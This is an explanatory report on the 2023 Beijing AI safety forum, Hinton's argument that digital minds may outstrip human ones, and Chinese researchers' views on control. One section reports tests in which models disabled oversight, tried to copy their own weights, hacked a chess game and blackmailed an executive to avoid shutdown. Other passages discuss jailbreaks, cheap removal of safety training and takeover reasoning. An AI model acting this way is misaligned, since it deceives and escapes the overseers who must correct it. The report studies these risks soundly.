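Concordia's account confirms that people from Anthropic, DeepMind, Tsinghua and Peking University gave speeches, but it names only Altman, Russell, Yao, Hinton and BAAI's director, Huang Tiejun. Anthropic's speaker was very probably Christopher Olah, who was named in LongPort's advance notice. The notice also lists Zhang Bo, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the release of a Chinese edition of Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*.

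David Krueger's role is less certain. He was in Beijing two days before the forum, according to Tsinghua AIR, and had already taken part in Concordia's lecture series on alignment for a Chinese audience. Neither LongPort nor Concordia mentions him at the forum, so he may have attended without speaking.

### What a student could have learned about alignment

Many Chinese safety researchers worked on making systems reliable or explaining them, and fewer worked on specifying a system's goals. In *AI Safety and AI Alignment*, slides for a summer school that year, Krueger (2023) follows DeepMind researchers in dividing AI safety into specification (defining a system's purpose), robustness (withstanding disturbances), and assurance (monitoring and controlling what the system does). The forum's announced topics included all three.

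On specification, the most concrete Chinese work came from Peking University, where the PAIR Lab had been releasing software for safer training since May. Its model Beaver used a variation on the human feedback that Altman had discussed. Instead of one score for each answer, the method learns a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harm. Training then looks for answers with a high value of

r − λc

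and raises λ whenever the average harm is above a chosen limit. Suppose one answer has r = 8 and c = 5, and a more cautious one has r = 5 and c = 1. The first wins when λ is 0.5, by 5.5 to 4.5, and the second wins when λ is 1, by 4 to 3. Developers no longer have to guess the right balance in advance, but they still have to choose the limit. Since the limit applies to the average, a few terrible answers can also hide among many harmless ones.

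Concordia reports that Beaver did better on safety measures than Alpaca, a Stanford model. Alpaca was easy to beat on these measures because Stanford had not trained it on human safety ratings. In 2026 companies still train chatbots on human ratings, but they also rely heavily on written principles and on ratings by other models.

LongPort's notice announced a discussion of how to make large models pursue the "correct" goals. Krueger had worked on a case in which a correct reward was not enough to do this. In 2022 he and his colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still avoid obstacles, but it had learned the wrong goal, and its training score had not revealed this. In 2026 developers look for such faults with much larger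 sets of tests, but they can still miss a fault that appears only in a situation they haven't tested.

Robustness was the most familiar subject. Researchers had known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, could make an image classifier mislabel it. Russell's slides include a stop sign that a classifier labeled as a 45 mph speed limit sign because of a few stickers. The corresponding problem for chatbots is the jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training. Developers have made jailbreaks much harder to find since 2023, but Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found them in every system it had tested.

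Olah's field was mechanistic interpretability, the subject of his talk that February, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023). Tegmark had presented some successes in the field, while Olah's group at Anthropic had recently explained why large networks are so hard to interpret. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The group attributed this to what it called superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

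In one of its experiments, a network stored five features in only two dimensions by arranging them like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, so reading one also picks up about 31% of its neighbour's signal (the cosine of 72 degrees). This interference does little harm if the features are rarely active at the same time, but a researcher who looks at one neuron sees a mixture of features. In 2025 Anthropic used interpretability tools to check whether a new Claude model recognised that it was being tested. As of 2026, such tools can be used to find particular faults in a large model but cannot be used to show that it has none.

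Scalable oversight, which Altman had recommended that morning, was the least developed of these lines of work. Companies now routinely use one model to review another's code and answers, but nobody has yet shown that a weaker model can reliably detect when a stronger one is hiding something.

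## Geoffrey Hinton's closing lecture: why digital minds may outstrip ours

Hinton closed the safety forum by asking why we should expect machines to become more intelligent than people, which the other speakers had mostly taken for granted. His answer was based on how computers store and share what they learn. Synced's account of the lecture covers the hardware and Hinton's warnings but omits the sharing of knowledge, on which his conclusion depends. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks, shows that he had given a lecture with the same title sixteen days earlier. This section takes the missing part of the argument from that lecture and from other talks of the same year.

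### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

A digital computer drives each transistor fully on or off, so the same program gives the same result on any machine, as do the same neural network weights, the numbers a network learns in training. If every computer running a model were destroyed, anyone with a backup of the weights could restore exactly what the model knew. Hinton calls such a model immortal. In the abstract of *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, a lecture that November, Hinton (2023) wrote that this immortality requires high energy use and precise manufacturing.

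An analog chip can do the same work far more cheaply. A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose that voltages V represent the inputs and that the conductances G of small components (how easily they let current through) represent the weights. The current through each component is its voltage times its conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so the physics does the arithmetic:

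I = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + …

With voltages of 0.2 and 0.1 and conductances of 3 and 5, the current is 1.1. But cheap components vary, so a second chip built to the same plan might have conductances of 3.6 and 4.2, which give 1.14, and such errors can build up over many layers. Each chip can learn to work with its own quirks, but then its weights are useless on another chip. Hinton calls this mortal computation because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. Brains work this way too, since one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain.

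The possible energy savings are large. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Google researchers estimated that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, roughly 370 times as much. Hinton told the Beijing audience that he had started investigating mortal computation to run and train large language models on much less energy. He did not expect it to replace the computers that keep track of bank balances. At a conference in December 2022, he had suggested using it for things like a cheap toaster that could hold a conversation.

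### Learning without backpropagation

Nearly all neural networks learn by backpropagation, which Hinton helped popularize in the 1980s. After the network produces an answer, the algorithm measures the error and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. This calculation requires an exact description of what every layer did, which nobody has for an analog chip with unknown quirks. Hinton also doubted that brains learn this way, according to Synced's *Geoffrey Hinton’s Forward-Forward Algorithm Charts a New Path for Neural Networks* (2022).

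He had presented an alternative in the December 2022 talk, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks*. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network sees real data in one pass and false data in the other, and every layer has its own goal, which is to be very active for real data and quiet for false data. In the main version, a layer whose neurons have activities y₁, y₂ and so on treats the probability that the data are real as

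1 / (1 + e^−(y₁² + y₂² + … − θ))

where θ is a threshold. If θ is 2, activities of 1.5 and 1 give a probability of 78%, while activities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 18%. Training adjusts the layer's weights to raise this figure for real data and lower it for false data, without any error signal from the layers above. Each layer also rescales its activities to a fixed total before passing them on. Otherwise the next layer could simply read the answer from that total and would learn nothing new.

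To teach a network to recognise handwritten digits, Hinton wrote a label into the corner of each picture. A picture of a 7 with the label 7 counted as real, and the same picture with the label 2 counted as false. He then classified a new picture by running it with all ten labels and choosing the label that produced the most activity. His paper compares the method with backpropagation on two standard sets of images:

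| Share of test images misclassified | Forward-Forward | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.36% | about 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) | 41% | 37% to 39% |

The results were less impressive than Synced suggested. The method took about three times as many passes through the MNIST data as backpropagation, and MNIST is an easy test. On CIFAR-10, the best networks of the time misclassified fewer than 1% of the images, though they used designs that Hinton had ruled out as unlike the brain. He acknowledged that his algorithm was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not generalise quite as well. As of late 2026, no leading developer has announced a flagship language model trained this way.

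Hinton had long assumed that making neural networks more like brains would make them better. By the spring of 2023 he suspected that digital networks trained by backpropagation already learned better than brains do, mainly because of how they share knowledge.

### Teaching and copying

A mortal system cannot pass its weights to another system, so it has to teach. The student adjusts itself to match the teacher's outputs. Hinton calls this distillation, a term from a 2015 paper he wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. In one of their experiments, a large network misread 67 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, and a smaller one with ordinary training misread 146. When the small network learned to imitate the probabilities the large one gave to all ten digits, it misread only 74. Those probabilities contain more information than the right answer alone. If the teacher gives a particular 2 a small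 chance of being a 7, the student learns something about the shape of both.

People do not get this extra information from one another, because a speaker produces only the words, not the probabilities of the other words that could have come next. Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits, according to Jason vs the Noise (2026), a personal blog.

Identical digital copies have a much faster method. Suppose k copies of a model start from the same weights w and each studies different material. Each copy calculates a gradient g, which shows how its error would change with every weight. All of them then make the same update, where η is a small step size:

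w_new = w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k) / k

One copy can study law and another medicine, and after many such updates every copy knows both. In the abstract of his November lecture, Hinton concluded that such agents could learn thousands of times more than any one person. The copies must start out identical. As Tegmark had explained the day before, swapping neurons within a layer leaves a network's output unchanged, so two networks that learned separately would store the same knowledge in different places, and averaging them would scramble it. But the copies don't need constant contact. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers trained eight copies of a language model that exchanged updates only every 500 steps, and the resulting model performed about as well as with constant exchange.

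*Hinton*, a page of notes on another of his lectures, gives his figure for digital minds as trillions of bits per exchange. Even one trillion bits is equivalent to ten billion sentences, which a teacher speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 1,600 years to say without a break.

This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because many of the bits in an update are redundant. In 2017 Yujun Lin and colleagues compressed such updates by a factor of 270 to 600 without losing accuracy. Their networks were much smaller than today's, but the same compression would cut the 1,600 years to between three and six. That is still a very large advantage for a single exchange, and training involves many thousands of exchanges.

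Human speech is also a poor measure of what mortal machines could do. Two analog chips could send each other full lists of probabilities by wire, which would come to 800,000 bits per token with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 16 bits per probability. Much of that would be redundant too, but the 100-bit limit comes from people having to talk, rather than from their knowledge being mortal.

### Does faster sharing mean greater intelligence?

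Hinton used doctors as an example of how more experience can improve judgement. A doctor who has seen 100 million patients will notice patterns that a doctor who has seen 1,000 cannot. If a disease affects one patient in 100,000, the second doctor has about a 1% chance of having seen a case, while the first has seen about 1,000 and can start to compare treatments.

But there are diminishing returns to adding copies. Averaging the gradients of many copies has the same effect as giving one copy a larger batch of examples before each update. OpenAI researchers led by Sam McCandlish found in 2018 that the number of updates needed to reach a given performance is roughly

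S = S_min (1 + B_c / B)

where B is the number of examples per update, S_min is the smallest number of updates that could ever be enough, and B_c is a critical batch size that depends on the task. At B_c, training takes twice the minimum. With ten times as many copies it takes 1.1 times the minimum, so learning is less than twice as fast. The critical size grows as a model improves, which keeps extra copies useful for longer, but they never become a substitute for time.

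People also learn far more from each example than language models do. A model reads trillions of words in training, while a teenager has probably heard or read a few hundred million at most. Hinton replied that GPT-4, once trained, learns new things very quickly, much as a physicist understands a new finding faster than a schoolchild does (Fortune, May 2023). This is true, but this learning happens within a conversation and doesn't change the weights, so the model's copies can't share it by averaging unless the developer later trains on the conversation.

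LeCun's objection concerns the kind of data models learn from. He later estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. If language models lack what people learn by seeing and acting, a million copies reading more text will lack it too. But Hinton's argument also applies to other digital systems. A thousand robots running LeCun's world model could explore different rooms and average what they learned, so his architecture would have the same advantage over people if it worked.

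Sharing therefore lets digital systems learn more than people can, and sooner, but this does not show that they will reason better from the same evidence. Developers have since made models much better at reasoning by having many copies attempt problems in parallel and updating the shared weights according to which attempts succeeded. That method uses the kind of sharing Hinton described, but it also requires answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming.

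Hinton told the Beijing audience that his "main contribution" was to say that superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he used to think. In May he had estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence, down from 30 to 50. The new range starts in 2028, so it is too early to tell whether he was right.

### Misuse, deception and control

Hinton expected bad actors to use superintelligent systems to win wars and manipulate voters. But he was most worried that the systems themselves would become extremely good at deceiving people. Such a system would not need a body, because it could get people to act for it. He said that someone who wanted to invade a building in Washington could get others to do it by deceiving them into thinking they were saving democracy. MIT Sloan reports that he had used this example, an obvious reference to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, in a talk in May. In that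 talk, he also said that machines would learn manipulation from the novels and the works of Machiavelli in their training data.

Synced does not record why Hinton thought a machine would want to deceive anyone, but he explains it in Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023): "There's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control." This is instrumental convergence, the argument Byrnes had made against LeCun's paper. A system that can break a trip to Beijing into smaller goals, as LeCun wanted, could also work out that it needs money and access to computers, and that it must avoid being switched off.

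This argument does not assume that an AI wants to dominate, so LeCun's usual reply, that intelligence brings no such wish, does not answer it. The disagreement is over whether hard-wired limits would rule out every harmful subgoal, including those the engineers had not thought of.

Whether control is worth seeking depends on the goal, however. Suppose a system can book a flight by ordinary means with a 98% chance of success. Seizing control of the airline would guarantee the booking, but a failed attempt would get the system shut down. The attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above 98%. Suppose instead that the system's goal is to make as much money as possible, and that control would bring in 1,000 times as much as honest work. Then a 0.1% chance of success is enough to break even. Intelligence by itself therefore does not produce a drive for control, but it raises the chance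 that an attempt would succeed, and an open-ended goal lowers the chance needed to make the attempt worthwhile.

Hinton's two main fears, misuse of AI and a takeover by AI, also differ in how much reason they give governments to cooperate. Governments have little reason to cooperate on misuse, because they may want to use AI against each other's voters and armies. But MIT Sloan quotes Hinton as saying that a takeover would be "bad for all of us", which is Tegmark's argument for cooperation.

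### Evidence from tests in 2025 and 2026

In June 2023 Hinton was mostly reasoning about machines that did not exist, but researchers have since tested parts of his argument on real models. Fortune China (2025) mentions a study of scheming and another of cheating at chess. In the scheming study, Apollo Research, a British organisation, gave models a goal and then let them discover that their developers intended something else. Five of the six leading models it tested schemed in at least one scenario, for instance by disabling oversight or trying to copy what they believed were their own weights to another server. In the chess study, Palisade Research told models to beat a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 37% of its attempts, in some cases by editing the file that recorded the position.

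Hinton said in July 2025 that models had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid shutdown, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. In the best-known test of this behavior, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left it few other ways to protect its goal. In a variant where the model could say whether it thought the situation was real, it used blackmail 55% of the time when it said the situation was real and 7% of the time when it said it was being tested.

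The results support the mechanism Hinton described. Nobody had given these models the goal of surviving or dominating, yet they lied and resisted replacement because doing so helped them achieve other goals. The results don't show how strong this tendency is. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argued in July 2025 that much of the research on scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked proper controls, and they compared it to the 1970s studies that claimed apes had learned language. A model trained on thousands of stories about rebellious machines may also be imitating them. That explanation is not very reassuring, since a model that acted out such a story with access to a real email account would still do harm.

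Training can reduce the behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo reported cutting the rate of covert rule-breaking in one model, o3, from 13% to 0.4%. This fits LeCun's view that engineers can correct faults as they find them, but the model had also become more likely to notice that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, warned in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so developers learn less from a model's good behaviour in a test. LeCun can answer that these are all language models, which he never thought controllable, but they are also the systems that companies sell.

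The most direct evidence about AI deceiving people comes from Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. In results published in December 2025, they found that further training made some models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The study measured changes of opinion after a conversation, which is far short of getting people to storm a building, but it shows that a developer who aims only for persuasion may also get falsehoods.

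### Machines that did not evolve

Hinton ended with what he called a "fairly small advantage". People built these machines, so the machines may lack the competitive, aggressive goals that evolution gave our ancestors. He thought people might also be able to give them ethical principles.

Hinton's first hope does little to answer his main fear, because machines without inherited aggression could still seek control as a subgoal. Language models might also learn human rivalry from text, along with the other goals Russell thought they could learn that way. Competition could also bring back a kind of evolution, because companies keep and copy the systems that do best against their competitors.

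Hinton, then 75, told the audience that he was old and hoped that "young and brilliant researchers like you" would work out how to get the benefits of superintelligence without letting it take control. Altman had asked Chinese researchers for help, whereas Hinton urged them to work on the problem themselves. He had no method to offer, and said he was nervous because he knew of no case in which something much less intelligent controlled something much more intelligent.

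Hinton has since said, in an interview published in December (Zhao, 2025), that a baby controls its mother, and that people should build superintelligent systems that care for them as a mother does. In Shanghai a few months earlier, he had repeated his warning about control, as Jin and Qian (2025) reported in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. According to Fortune China, he thinks the maternal design would last because a superintelligent mother would not want people to die, and so would not want to get rid of her instinct.

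The same reasoning applies to any goal. If a caring machine would resist changes to its care, so would a machine with a slightly wrong idea of care. People would have to get the instinct right before the machine became strong enough to stop them from changing it. A mother also decides what is good for her baby, so Hinton's solution would keep people alive but leave them with much less control than Russell wanted.

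## How Chinese researchers and media responded

At the safety forum, BAAI's director, Huang Tiejun, shared Hinton's doubt that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. Chinese views varied, even within BAAI. Its chairman put more weight on immediate risks, and the vice minister who spoke at the opening talked mostly about economic growth.

### Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi on losing control

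According to Concordia AI, Huang discussed how hard it would be for people to control something more intelligent than themselves. He said the discussion could not be closed because people knew too little about building safe AI.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that Huang had thought about this for years. In 2015 he wrote about a machine "superbrain" and hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted he might be too optimistic. In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the risks of AGI. Parts of the paper are confused. It recommends evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection, as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but then calls this extremely difficult and concludes that only a complete simulation of a human brain would work.

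BAAI (2023) wrote in *通用人工智能发展和治理需同步*, an October article for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, that it wanted to encourage AI that can handle many different tasks but guard strictly against AI that matches or exceeds people at everything. It cited Ashby's law, a principle from control theory, which it took to mean that an effective controller must be as complex as the system it controls. BAAI concluded that people could not, even in theory, control an AGI stronger than themselves.

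The law is narrower than that. Suppose a machine can cause trouble in D different ways and people have R possible responses. If any given response leads to a different outcome for each kind of trouble, then even the best choice of responses leaves at least

D / R

different outcomes. With 12 kinds of trouble and 4 responses, there are at least 3 outcomes, so people who wanted a single safe outcome would need 12 responses. But an off switch breaks the condition, because it leads to the same outcome whatever the machine was doing. The law therefore doesn't prove that control is impossible. A machine might still disable the switch or talk people out of using it, as Hinton feared, but whether it could do so depends on its abilities and on people's precautions.

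BAAI also wrote that nobody could predict when the AI it wanted to encourage would become the AI it wanted to prevent. That makes its policy hard to follow, because developers can't know when to stop. BAAI did call for research on how the change might happen.

A month before the conference, Shen (2023) interviewed Zeng Yi for Wenhui Daily, a Shanghai newspaper, about why he had signed the March letter. Zeng was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his centre at BAAI had written the Beijing AI Principles. Zeng said that companies were rushing to build large models but seldom explained how they would prevent harm, and that potential risks could become real within weeks. He thought six months was too short to deal with the risks but much better than no preparation. He also said that AI might be a more urgent problem than climate change.

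Yet Zeng also said that ChatGPT only looked intelligent and had no real understanding. He supported a pause anyway, because he objected to people handing decisions to a tool that cannot bear responsibility for them. If a hospital lets a model choose a treatment and the patient dies, nobody can hold the model to account.

Zeng feared that later AI systems could cause human extinction. He told the UN Security Council in July that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. He also wanted people to keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons. Five days before the conference, Global Times had published his article *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023), in which he asked countries to share the benefits of AI and work together to keep it safe.

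Three prominent Chinese researchers definitely signed at least one of that spring's two public appeals:

| | March letter asking for a pause | May statement on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Signed | Signed |
| Huang Tiejun | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Zhang Yaqin | Unconfirmed | Signed |

The early list for the March letter contained false signatures, including one for LeCun, so the signatures on it need later confirmation. Zeng defended his in the interview with Shen. Huang still spoke well of the letter in 2025, when he claimed that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 because of it. This is implausible, because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

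### Can smarter models be safer?

Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's chairman, told WIRED that the academy had long worked on more immediate risks and that "smarter models can actually make things safer". There is some evidence for the second claim. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported that the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content, and 40% more likely to give factual answers in its internal tests. But OpenAI had also spent six months making GPT-4 safer, so greater intelligence does not explain all of the improvement.

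Some faults get worse as models grow. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. As Russell argued, a more capable machine can also do more harm if its objective is wrong. Zhang's claim therefore answers concerns about false or clumsy output better than it answers Huang's worry about control.

Shen's newspaper page also included two calmer experts. Liang Zheng, deputy head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, described the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, but by the time those effects are clear, it is often too late or too expensive to act. Liang thought societies had usually escaped this by adjusting as they went. For example, carmakers fitted brakes before cars sold in large numbers and were still adding airbags a century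 later. He thought governments were also responding to generative AI fairly quickly, and mentioned the draft rules China had published in April.

Liang admitted that AI was developing unusually fast, which weakens his comparison. The comparison also has the same limit as LeCun's with jets, since carmakers could learn from each crash.

Zhang Weiqiang worked at RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua and sells AI security tools. He thought a chatbot's false statements were technical defects, not signs of self-awareness. He was more concerned about personalised phishing emails, voices copied from three seconds of recording, and people who accept a chatbot's one answer instead of comparing several. RealAI had shown in April that a small number of doctored images could stop Meta's SAM, a model that picks out objects in pictures, from working properly.

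### What officials and scientists meant by control

LongPort's advance notice listed Zhang Bo, RealAI's chief scientist and one of the founders of AI research in China, for the safety forum. Press accounts of the forum do not describe a talk by him, but he had often discussed control of AI elsewhere. At a conference in 2022, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots' intelligence approached their own, but had already lost control while machines were still rudimentary.

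Zhang Bo meant that neural networks are unpredictable and easy to fool, which is different from a machine taking power. He proposed a "third generation" of AI that combines the explicit knowledge of older expert systems with learning from data. He also doubted LeCun's promise of machines that were both highly intelligent and subservient, because he thought an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative. He wanted restrictions on any machine more intelligent than people. His job gave him some incentive to stress such dangers, since RealAI sells protection against some of them.

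The Chinese vocabulary makes it easy to confuse these concerns. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of AI "loss of control". The ordinary word covers both a machine malfunctioning and people no longer being able to manage it. According to Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the Chinese term for AI safety also includes AI security, such as protecting a model from hackers. An official who calls for "safe and controllable" AI may therefore be thinking of a takeover, a data leak or forbidden political content. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, was clearer at the Security Council in July, when he said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

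Vice minister Wu Zhaohui put far more emphasis on growth in his conference speech. According to the news report that CSIS translated, he expected combinations of human and machine abilities to produce "superintelligence and fusion intelligence", which would be increasingly valuable and increasingly disruptive. Wu used the word superintelligence to describe future progress, while Tegmark and Hinton used it as a warning. He said ChatGPT would change how people divided work, create new business models and lower production costs. The report mentions unspecified "challenges" and a closing appeal for international cooperation and open sharing, but not the possibility of machines escaping control.

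Other influential people stressed national development that spring. Huanqiu's *2030年我国人工智能核心产业规模将超过1万亿元* (2023) summarised a May speech by Bai Chunli, a former head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He wanted a "whole-nation" effort, in which the state concentrates resources on strategic technologies, to make up for China's weak core technology and shortage of top researchers. In the same speech in which he warned about losing control, Robin Li of Baidu said that one first had to get to the card table to have a say in the rules. On this view, a country that is cautious too early loses influence.

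Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University who had recently won China's highest AI award, also attended the conference. China Policy and Synced mention him but do not report what he said, so his attendance is not evidence for any of these positions.

### WuDao 3.0 and the case for openness

On 9 June, the day before he warned about control, Huang presented WuDao 3.0. Synced reports that its Aquila language models had either 7 billion or 33 billion parameters and handled both Chinese and English. WuDao 3.0 also included models for chat, code and images. China Policy says the Aquila licence allowed the models to be used in commercial products, but notes that BAAI had not released the training data. China Policy also doubted BAAI's claim that the models complied with Chinese data rules, because they were trained on ordinary internet sources such as Wikipedia.

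Anyone with a good gaming graphics card could run the smaller model without BAAI's help. At 16 bits each, its 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes, which fits in the card's memory. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would need 350 gigabytes.

BAAI also opened FlagEval, a platform for testing models on more than 30 abilities, five tasks and four categories of measurement, which multiply to the figure of 600 that BAAI advertised. Its 84,433 questions came from 22 datasets. It measured accuracy, efficiency and robustness, but Synced mentions no test of whether a model could deceive its developers or help someone make a weapon. This was typical of the time, since Concordia found in an October 2023 survey that Chinese safety tests did not focus on dangerous abilities.

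Huang defended openness in an interview with the state-run China Daily (Cheng, 2023, *Large models to be key infrastructure in future*). He expected large models to become infrastructure for all of society, like water, electricity and coal. He also expected that nobody would have a closed monopoly, the government would do the overall planning, and the market would be the main driving force. China already had at least 79 large language models by May, so a good shared model could have saved some developers the expense of training their own. In its October article, BAAI also endorsed a Chinese government initiative that encouraged countries to share their knowledge of AI and make the technology open source.

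Safety researchers also benefited from Meta's decision to give researchers access to LLaMA's parameters. Peking University needed those parameters to make Beaver, a version of LLaMA trained to be less harmful.

Unlike a power company, which can cut off a customer, a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Users can also undo its safety training. In October 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had spent less than $200 retraining Meta's Llama 2 chat models to rarely refuse harmful requests. A developer who releases a model's parameters therefore has to consider what the model could do without safeguards.

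Some Chinese experts saw this risk too. In a document from Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Yaqin recommended mandatory registration for systems above certain capability levels, including open-source copies and modified versions. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy immediately. No government could reliably enforce this once thousands of people had the model on their own computers.

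Aquila was much too weak to cause the disasters discussed at the forum, so the benefits of releasing it probably outweighed the risks. BAAI's promise in October to keep its technology fully open is harder to defend, because BAAI said in the same article that nobody could predict when general-purpose AI would become uncontrollable. A developer who believes that should test each model before releasing it and keep the most dangerous ones closed, but BAAI named no level of capability at which it would stop releasing its models openly.

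### The conference in the Chinese press

Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) presents the conference as having a single message. It names LeCun among the speakers but doesn't mention that he thought the dangers were overstated. It quotes Tegmark praising China's growing influence and unnamed experts who saw American "decoupling" (cutting technological ties) as an obstacle to cooperation.

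The paper names one expert, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences. He thought countries would find it hard to agree on international rules but might cooperate in certain areas. In the paper's first report, he urged some nations to drop their mentality of "small courtyards and high walls". He was criticizing Washington's "small yard, high fence" policy of strict controls on a limited number of sensitive technologies.

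Wang had a point, because the chip restrictions gave Beijing a reason to suspect that any American proposal to limit AI was another attempt to hold China back. But countries can agree on safety while restricting trade. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons in the 1970s while Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Global Times also put the burden on Washington and did not discuss what Beijing could do, such as asking Chinese laboratories to publish their safety tests.

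A month later, Cheng wrote that Huang's remarks on cooperation echoed Altman's speech, but the two had little in common beyond the word "cooperation". Huang predicted that companies in the same market would come to work together, whereas Altman wanted scientists in rival countries to solve a technical problem together.

Other outlets gave readers more of the speakers' own arguments. PingWest published LeCun's talk on the day he gave it, and Wallstreetcn reported the dialogue between Yao and Russell within hours. Such coverage was normal, according to Bit Wise, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. In *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024), Bit Wise wrote that several Chinese outlets quickly translate whatever Altman, Bengio or Russell says in an interview, while English-speaking readers seldom engage with Chinese thinkers on AI governance.

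### Were the speakers representative?

Concordia's October 2023 survey found that extreme risks had become a common subject of debate among Chinese experts that year. At least thirteen notable Chinese laboratories had published preliminary papers on AI safety. But the survey also found that laboratories had mostly taken a passive approach to governing their own work on these risks. The tests they described publicly mainly checked for false or offensive answers. Concordia promotes safety research and co-hosted the forum, so it had an interest in finding enthusiasm for safety, which makes its criticism of the laboratories more convincing.

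Chinese research on AI safety grew quickly afterwards. In its 2024 report, Concordia counted about 130 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI over 13 months, averaging six a month for the first seven months and nearly 15 a month for the next six. Eleven groups, mostly at universities, wrote a large share of them. The count includes work on watermarks and on detecting faked images, so it overstates how many researchers were studying loss of control. Interpretability, the field Tegmark had recommended in Beijing, received relatively little attention. Industry associations also set up safety projects, but mainly for content and data security.

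Sixth Tone, an English-language outlet in Shanghai, cited the activity of leading experts to rebut a belief abroad that China was uninterested in AI risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that China, like other countries, might have limited motivation to address catastrophic risks because its leadership's immediate priority was innovation to stimulate growth. Both views can be right, since many scientists can worry about a danger that their government treats as secondary.

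*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that the scientists were not just saying what foreigners wanted to hear, because most of the statements it examines were in Chinese, often in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. Experts have considerable freedom to speak when the party has not settled on a position. Some scientists may just want to look farsighted, but this is less likely of Huang, who had been writing about the subject since 2015.

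Despite its sincerity, BAAI has not become a major producer of safety research. Huang has called for spending as much on dealing with risks as on development, though he doubted that this was realistic. In 2025 he said that people should build stronger shields instead of worrying that the spear was too sharp. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more safety work. It supports one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China and has produced much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. It also has state backing, so state backing does not explain why BAAI has done so little.

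## From the conference to formal scientific dialogues, 2023 to 2024

BAAI did more for AI safety as a host than through its own research. At least seven people who took part in the June conference later signed joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. But many of the relationships behind those meetings began before the conference.

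### Contacts before June 2023

Brian Tse, whose organisation Concordia co-hosted the safety forum, had worked with BAAI several years earlier. In *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalls helping BAAI develop one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He does not name the principles, but his description fits the Beijing AI Principles of 2019. Around the same time, he advised OpenAI on releasing early language models such as GPT-2. He therefore had contacts at both BAAI and OpenAI about four years before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the forum.

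Russell also knew BAAI's leaders. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, Russell's book on alignment. By February 2022 Zhang had discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at a leading Chinese AI conference. Russell gave his November 2022 talk at Andrew Yao's institute, so his dialogue with Yao in June 2023 was probably not their first contact.

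Tegmark had also visited China before. Huang's 2021 paper on the risks of AGI cited Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, and Tegmark, David Krueger and Brian Christian lectured in Concordia's series on alignment. Concordia had therefore already introduced some of the Westerners on the June programme to Chinese researchers.

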